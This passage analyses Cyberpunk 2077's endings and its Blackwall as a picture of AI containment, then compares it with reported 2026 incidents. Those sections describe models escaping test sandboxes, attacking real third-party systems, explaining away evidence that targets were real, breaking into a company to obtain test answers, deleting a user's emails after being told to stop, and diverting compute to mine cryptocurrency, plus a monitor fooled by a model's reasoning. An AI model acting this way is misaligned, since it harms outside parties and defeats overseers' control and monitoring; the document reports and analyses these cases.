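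McCarter doesn't discuss Temperance in detail, but his argument supports the same reading. He thinks the ability to resist the instinct to survive raises people above other animals. There is also a practical case for the gift. Game8 describes an agreement between V and a hesitant Johnny, and suggests that Johnny has more use for the body. V would get six months from it, while Johnny might get decades.

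Johnny doesn't want V's body. Sasko said that by this point Johnny would tell V not to give it up. The gift can still be generous even though he objects, but he has to live with V's face and V's grieving friends. On Rogue's route it may not be a gift at all, because Johnny controls the body and decides who gets it. He can keep it and send V away with Alt.

The bleakest possibility is that Alt absorbs V. She has just forced every other engram in Mikoshi to merge with her, and V is now an engram too. In the endings where Johnny goes with her instead, Gamepressure's guide describes him as becoming part of the code beyond the Blackwall. If Alt absorbs him, she would probably absorb V as well. But the guide doesn't specify whether the code is Alt's, and the phrase may only mean that Johnny now lives there as data.

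Alt's conduct towards V and Johnny also counts against this reading. When they talk in cyberspace, she already controls Mikoshi and could absorb them both, but she keeps them separate, explains the problem with the body and waits for a decision. If she only wanted more minds, she would have no reason to let one of them go. She may make an exception for them because of the bargain or her past with Johnny. But the bargain covers only their separation and V's return to the body, so it doesn't protect whoever goes with her.

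Someone who welcomes merger could reply that absorption isn't death. If Alt keeps V's memories and some of V's character, V might survive as part of a much larger mind, free of the illness and the need for a body. But V would be one contributor among many, and a mind that also remembered being each of Soulkiller's victims and each of Arasaka's clients wouldn't be much like V.

The stored minds also seem to change Alt very little. After the merger, she talks to V and Johnny much as she did before, with the same detachment and the same plan. If the others had joined her on roughly equal terms, there would probably be some sign of them. She seems instead to have used them as material. She might still hold their memories, but that would be closer to keeping old files than to survival.

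### Who agreed to what

V agrees to let Alt use Soulkiller but doesn't yet know that the body will last only six months. V is also dying and has few alternatives, so the agreement isn't completely free. Still, V hears the plan in advance, and V or Johnny later chooses between the body and the Net.

Nobody asks the people in Mikoshi whether they want to merge with a rogue AI. Arasaka's clients may have agreed to have their minds stored, but Arasaka copied Soulkiller's victims against their will, and Alt now absorbs them against their will too.

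V gets a choice because V had something to offer Alt, unlike the other engrams, and came with Johnny, whom Alt used to know. Nothing about the engrams themselves explains the difference, since after Soulkiller V is a stored mind like the rest. Anyone who thinks V's engram is worth saving should think the same of the others.

V and Johnny bear some of the responsibility, because they give Alt access to other people's minds in exchange for V's treatment. The wiki's summary of the bargain includes destroying Mikoshi but not merging with the minds inside, so V may not know what Alt will do to them. But V knows there are people in Mikoshi and never asks what will happen to them before letting Alt in.

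This is especially awkward for Johnny. In the quest *Tapeworm*, he tells V that the corporations have long controlled people's lives and that "now they're after our souls!" Montanari connects the line with how technology shapes the individual, and sees Johnny's wider fight as one over inequality and access to resources. Yet Johnny then helps give Alt the souls stored in Mikoshi. The people she absorbs have no more say than they had under Arasaka, even though she isn't a corporation and doesn't charge a fee.

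Alt's actions are partly defensible. Leaving the engrams alone would have meant leaving them to Arasaka, which could search, copy or delete them. Releasing them into the Net could have driven them insane. With Smasher on his way, she might not have had time to consult everyone. But she found time to discuss V's options, and in the tabletop history she had already found another solution for people like them. The tower's staff had even less chance to object. Some of them were presumably guards who would have tried to stop V, but Alt killed everyone in the area.

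Johnny's consent has been in doubt since Arasaka first copied him. Bullet Points Monthly's *The Cool Kids Club* (2021) calls his condition an ugly form of dehumanisation, because he can be present in the world only as much as V allows. In Mikoshi he becomes V's equal for the first time, since either of them can have the body. If V insists on giving it to him, V is still deciding the course of his life, though this time with kind intentions.

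The Devil ending has the clearest formal consent. V signs a contract before Arasaka stores their mind, and nobody forces them to sign. But V is dying, Arasaka has just failed to cure them, and it promises them a body only at some unknown date. Yorinobu's fate also suggests that this body could be taken from somebody who never agreed to give it up.

### Transhumanism and the player

Montanari cites the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by around 2030 people will be able to gain a kind of immortality by scanning their brains and transferring the contents to a computer. The transfer works in *Cyberpunk 2077*, and Montanari argues that the game uses it to criticise the hope behind Kurzweil's prediction. Better technology has not made people equal, because the corporations own it. In a text the player can find early on, employers already require workers to have implants.

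Montanari also observes that whoever keeps the body after the separation feels empty and incomplete. This could be grief, since V and Johnny have shared a head for weeks and become friends. It could also mean Soulkiller didn't separate them cleanly. If Hellman was right that V had become both people at once, there may have been no complete V for Alt to recover, and each may have left something in the other.

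The study connects this with critics of transhumanism such as Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, who think that suffering and death give human life part of its value. V's story only partly supports them, because V would gladly accept a working cure, and most players would accept it for V. The endings better support Montanari's point about ownership and Chris Lay's similar argument about corporate control, because every treatment V finds belongs to someone who wants something in return.

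Montanari also claims that human beings haven't transcended themselves in Night City, where people still want cars, sex and better jobs. That is true of the city, but Alt lives just outside it. She has outlasted her body, can take over a corporate headquarters and has absorbed other minds, which makes her much closer to what transhumanists mean by a posthuman than anyone with a cybernetic arm. *Cyberpunk 2077* therefore contains a successful transcendence of human limits, and it is frightening because she achieves it partly by harming other people.

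The question of who joins with whom also applies to the player and the character. *From Player to Posthuman*, an article published in *Games and Culture* in December 2025, proposes a posthuman approach in which the character can also affect the player. It challenges the traditional view of the character as an extension of the player, like an artificial limb, which assumes that the player has a stable self that using the character doesn't change.

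The Temperance ending is a good test of the older view that V is only a tool, like an artificial limb. The player has spent dozens of hours deciding what V says and whom V trusts, but now has to use the same body to buy a guitar as Johnny. Many players will feel that someone is missing. If V were only a tool, they would have lost nothing, because the body still walks, talks and obeys the controls. They must therefore be missing the person they helped to create.

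Sarzyński told GamesRadar+ that the studio wanted to leave players uneasy and without straight answers. The studio considered other ideas for the expansion, but none continued the story past the endings, partly because that would have meant choosing one ending and invalidating the rest. For now, players who send V across the bridge know only as much as Johnny does about what is on the other side.

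## The Blackwall as a picture of AI containment

Containment means keeping an AI from affecting the outside world by restricting its connections, whatever its goals are. The Blackwall does this to everything in the Old Net at once. Much of the story suggests that it can't work for ever, and the case against it goes like this:

1. NetWatch built the wall after people had already lost control of the AIs.
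2. The wall keeps AIs and people apart without changing what the AIs want.
3. The guard may itself be an AI, and could turn on the people it protects.
4. People keep opening the wall because they want something from the other side.

If all of this is true, the wall can delay a disaster but probably can't prevent one.

### How well the story supports the argument

The timing fits *Cyberpunk 2077*, where NetWatch puts up the wall only after attempts to rebuild the Net have failed. But people can only lose control of something they once controlled. Arasaka and Militech presumably controlled their military AIs until Bartmoss struck. Nobody had ever controlled the minds that emerged from whole regions of the Net, and the ghosts were once people. Because NetWatch started late, it had to draw its line through systems that were already running, and the wall does nothing about AIs on the human side,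 such as Delamain.

The AIs behind the wall are still testing it in 2077, and Alt says they want bodies. Three decades of separation have evidently not ended their interest in people, and may have made matters worse, since nobody has been able to check on the AIs or influence them during that time. Most of the ghosts, however, would like to be left alone, so the wall suits them. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, Alt turned her refuge into a place where all AIs could live among their own kind. The wall is needed only for the AIs that still want something from people, but it has to stop all of them.

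The claim that the Blackwall is itself an AI guard that could turn on people has the least support. Only one of the game's two database entries on the wall calls it an AI, and nobody in the story sees it turn on anyone. The argument doesn't need this claim, because AIs that want to get in and people willing to open the wall are enough to cause a breach. NetWatch, however, does misuse its position as a guard when it attacks Alt through the connection Brigitte has opened.

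The best-supported claim is that people open the wall themselves. The Voodoo Boys want allies, Arasaka wants lost data, President Myers wants a weapon and V wants a cure. The fan article in *最后防线* adds netrunner groups that expect freed AIs to help them conquer the virtual world. But people may not cause every breach. Mosley talks about attacks from behind the wall, and according to TV Tropes, there are hints that some AIs can breach it on their own. The player mostly sees the breaches that people cause, and NetWatch keeps quiet about the rest.

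The wall's record is also better than the argument suggests. By 2077 it has stood for about thirty years, people have a wide network again, and the AIs haven't overrun the world. That was a long time in which to find a better solution, but nobody in the games seems to have looked for one. NetWatch used the wall to gain more access to the Net, and the government turned Songbird into a link to the AIs. The story is therefore a stronger criticism of what people did with the time than of the decision to build the wall.

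### The wall as enclosure

The wall can also be read as a land grab. English landowners once fenced off common land and called it an improvement, and NetWatch and the corporations may have done something similar to the Net. On this reading, the AIs are exiles, and the danger they pose is the excuse for the wall. The wall's effects fit this reading quite well, because it trapped hackers NetWatch disliked and left NetWatch with powers nobody else had.

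Cyberpunk Wiki's *The Wall* reproduces an in-game text that invites the same suspicion about another wall, the one on the border between North and South California. Officials say this wall ensures freedom and safety. The text's author accepts that smuggling is a problem, and even that travellers give up some privacy at the border, but clearly doubts that the official reasons fully explain the wall. The two readings of the Blackwall are likewise compatible, since the AIs can be dangerous and NetWatch can still profit from the danger.

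The enclosure reading fails if it treats the threat as invented, because the R.A.B.I.D.S. attacked everyone they met and Alt kills a room full of netrunners. "Exile" also doesn't quite describe what happened to the AIs. People left the old network first and settled for a slower, smaller one, while the AIs kept the original, so the people of Night City may be the ones who are contained.

The artist Cyanne van den Houten applies the idea of exile to real chatbots. The Onassis Foundation's *Behind the Black Wall* page describes an installation, shown in an early form in 2025, that began as an imaginary recovery centre for "rogue" AIs. Its "blackwall" is a closed-off zone where chatbots end up after their makers withdraw them. They include Microsoft's Zo, Meta's scientific-text model Galactica, and Tay, which Microsoft took offline in less than a day because of what it was writing. The visitor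 plays an archivist who wakes the chatbots and listens to them. They fall silent if the visitor walks away. Some have bodies made of discarded electronics. The page doesn't mention the Cyberpunk games, so it's unclear whether the name comes from them.

Van den Houten usefully questions who gets to call an AI rogue. Users had pushed Tay into writing things that embarrassed its owner, but it hadn't escaped from anywhere. Still, a chatbot that nobody runs is unlike an exile, who goes on living somewhere else. Van den Houten also accepts that many of these systems were flawed from the start because their makers trained them on biased data. The installation works better as criticism of the companies than as a defence of the chatbots, since it gives little reason to think that Tay minded being shut down. The AIs in the games, by contrast, have desires and know they can die.

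It could be very hard to find out whether a contained AI minds being contained. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) discusses tests for consciousness in an artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as a human being. Containment puts a barrier between the AI and the instruments that would test it, so the stronger the containment, the less anyone outside can learn about whether the AI minds it. *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) suggests that people might regard the AI as malicious software and that the AI might regard the containment system the same way. Netrunners whom the Blackwall trapped in the Old Net would probably have shared the AI's view.

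### The older idea of a box

Researchers were discussing AI containment, which they often call "boxing", well before *Cyberpunk 2077* came out. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), drawing on earlier work, defines a box as something meant to prevent, detect or otherwise control whatever passes between an AGI and people. Because the definition includes detection, a box needs someone to watch it, as NetWatch watches the Blackwall.

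Unlike the Blackwall, a box is built before anything goes wrong, around a system its makers already have. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, described a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for Guillotine, a sealed environment for running powerful models. The centre compared it to the containment structures at nuclear power plants, which engineers build before they start the reactor, whereas the Blackwall is closer to the concrete poured over a reactor after a meltdown.

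Sandberg (2010) wrote a scenario for another science-fiction tabletop game, *Eclipse Phase*, that follows the box much more closely. A secret team on a remote moon starts up AIs inside virtual worlds, asks them questions and watches for any sign that they are getting out of control. If something goes wrong, the team can destroy the base. A second team elsewhere can also destroy it, and has a warhead hidden on the moon.

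Sandberg's researchers are far more careful than anyone in *Cyberpunk*, but they share the Voodoo Boys' weakness of wanting something from the AI. A box that let nothing out would be safe but useless, because nobody would hear the answers. Every practical box therefore has an opening, and somebody has to decide what may pass through it.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models being tested had reached computer systems outside the test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases involving its Claude models. In each case, the model had to find information hidden on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The testers told the model it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

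| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
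| An internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated third parties | Decided it was in a copy of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the containment. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. TechSpot quotes the company calling them a "failure of operational security", though the company also conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

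By September, Anthropic thought the models were more at fault than it had first believed. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and kept trying to finish the task even when this could hurt someone.

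These cases support the second claim in the argument about the Blackwall. The company believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, but a wall that doesn't change how an AI behaves has to work every time. The company also calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense" and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail.

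They also make an AI guard seem less exotic. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for more. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the search found no others as serious. Anthropic also tested several automatic monitors on the known cases. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A loyal guard that believes a bad excuse may be a more realistic problem than the rebellion people fear from the Blackwall.

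Some incidents that summer did not come from badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in July in which the AI got out of its isolated environment by itself and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. So there are real counterparts both to people opening the Blackwall and to an AI breaking through it.

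### Where the fiction misleads

NetWatch needs the Blackwall because it can't turn off the servers the AIs run on. Most leading AI models run on computers that their makers own or rent, so the makers can shut them down. Anthropic could also use its records to work out what its models had done, whereas nobody in Night City has a comparable record of the Old Net. The comparison is closer for models that companies release for anyone to download, because their makers can't recall every copy. Even those models need someone to supply a computer and, usually, someone to give them a task.

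The word "rogue" causes more confusion. In *Cyberpunk RED*, an AI goes rogue when it no longer wants to work for people and escapes. Anthropic's models did nearly the opposite. They kept working on their assigned exercise for about 10 to 34 hours per run, and did harm because they persisted with it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between models. Someone who had learned about dangerous AI from these games might watch for rebellion and overlook an AI that does harm by persisting with its assigned task.

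The contrast isn't perfect. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger lists three incidents from three weeks in March and argues that rogue AI is no longer hypothetical. One AI agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code. Another kept deleting its user's emails after she told it to stop. A third secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, much like the tabletop AIs that steal processing time to stay alive. Three different incidents are weak evidence of a pattern, but the third suggests that a real AI can take resources nobody meant it to have.

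The games are also misleading about where dangerous behaviour comes from. Their AIs mutate in a war in cyberspace, or wake up by accident in a large computer. The faults in Claude came from training, the process in which developers adjust a model until it behaves more or less as they want. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, because a model may act differently when the danger is real.

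Thirty per cent is still a lot, but NetWatch has no equivalent of this work. It can fight the AIs, bargain with them or shut them out. Nobody in the story proposes to change how they behave, perhaps because nobody could get close enough to try. This is the main reason to treat the Blackwall as a picture of containment when no other method is left, and not as a model of AI safety in general.

NetWatch's secrecy about the attacks it stops is closer to a real issue. Anthropic published its findings, along with a full record of the Mythos 5 incident, and agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate. That is much better than anything Mosley offers V. But even a company that wants to be open can disclose only the failures it has noticed, and Anthropic didn't find the earliest of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August, after its first search had missed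 it.

### Influence on thinking about AI

No well-known research paper or policy proposal on AI containment uses the Blackwall as its model. *Cyberpunk 2077* is popular, and *Paramount Will Follow 'Street Fighter' and 'Call of Duty' With 'Cyberpunk 2077'* (Lussier, 2026) reported in October that Paramount was developing a film of it with CD Projekt Red. A film could make the Blackwall far better known, but popularity doesn't show that anyone who works on AI has learned anything from it.

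Journalists have come closest to comparing the Blackwall with real AI containment. *OpenAI And Hugging Face Confirm An AI System Went Rogue* (Shepard, 2026), an article on the OpenAI incident for the games site Kotaku, recalls Pondsmith's remark that *Cyberpunk* is "a warning, not an aspiration". It doesn't mention the Blackwall, although a story about an AI getting out of a closed environment was an obvious chance to do so. The developer Simon Willison compared the incident to science fiction more broadly in the title of his blog post, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Neither piece uses the games to explain what went wrong.

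Researchers have studied the game's technology but overlooked the Blackwall. In *A Cyberpunk 2077 perspective on the prediction and understanding of future technology*, Bordallo López and Álvarez Casado (2023) compare the game's implants, driverless cars and smart mirrors with the technology of the time. They group its self-aware AIs with personal assistants, ask whether such AIs would deserve rights, and call it increasingly important to align AI with human values. But they never mention the Blackwall, the game's main answer to AIs that don't share those values. An earlier Verdict article, from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, likewise matched the game's simplest AIs with chatbots and self-driving software.

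People who want a comparison for AI containment tend to choose something other than the Blackwall. The Berkman Klein Center chose a nuclear power plant. Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, suggests taking many systems off the internet now that people share it with tireless AI hackers. The title seems to refer to *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a warship that survives an attack by machines because its commander refused to network its computers. Sloan admits that someone could still carry an infected USB stick into a disconnected system. The proposal closely resembles the separate city networks of *Cyberpunk RED*, which shows how easily people can arrive at the same idea without the games.

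The novelist Charles Stross, quoted in Willison (2023), thinks technology billionaires read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". If he is right, the genre has influenced the industry by making its dystopias look attractive. But his complaint is about novels from the 1980s, which predate the Blackwall.

The Blackwall's clearest documented influence is on a company's name. BotGuard, an Estonian security firm, renamed itself BlackWall, and ITKeyMedia reports that its technology chief, Denis Prochko, chose the name as a reference to *Cyberpunk 2077*. In March 2025 the firm raised 45 million dollars. Its main product, GateKeeper, sits in front of websites and tries to tell human visitors from malicious bots, some of which imitate people almost perfectly. According to the company, it filters out about 35% of traffic on average. The fictional wall similarly has to recognise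 AIs that pretend to be something else, but GateKeeper's purpose is to protect shops and web hosts from fraud and stolen passwords, not to contain AIs.
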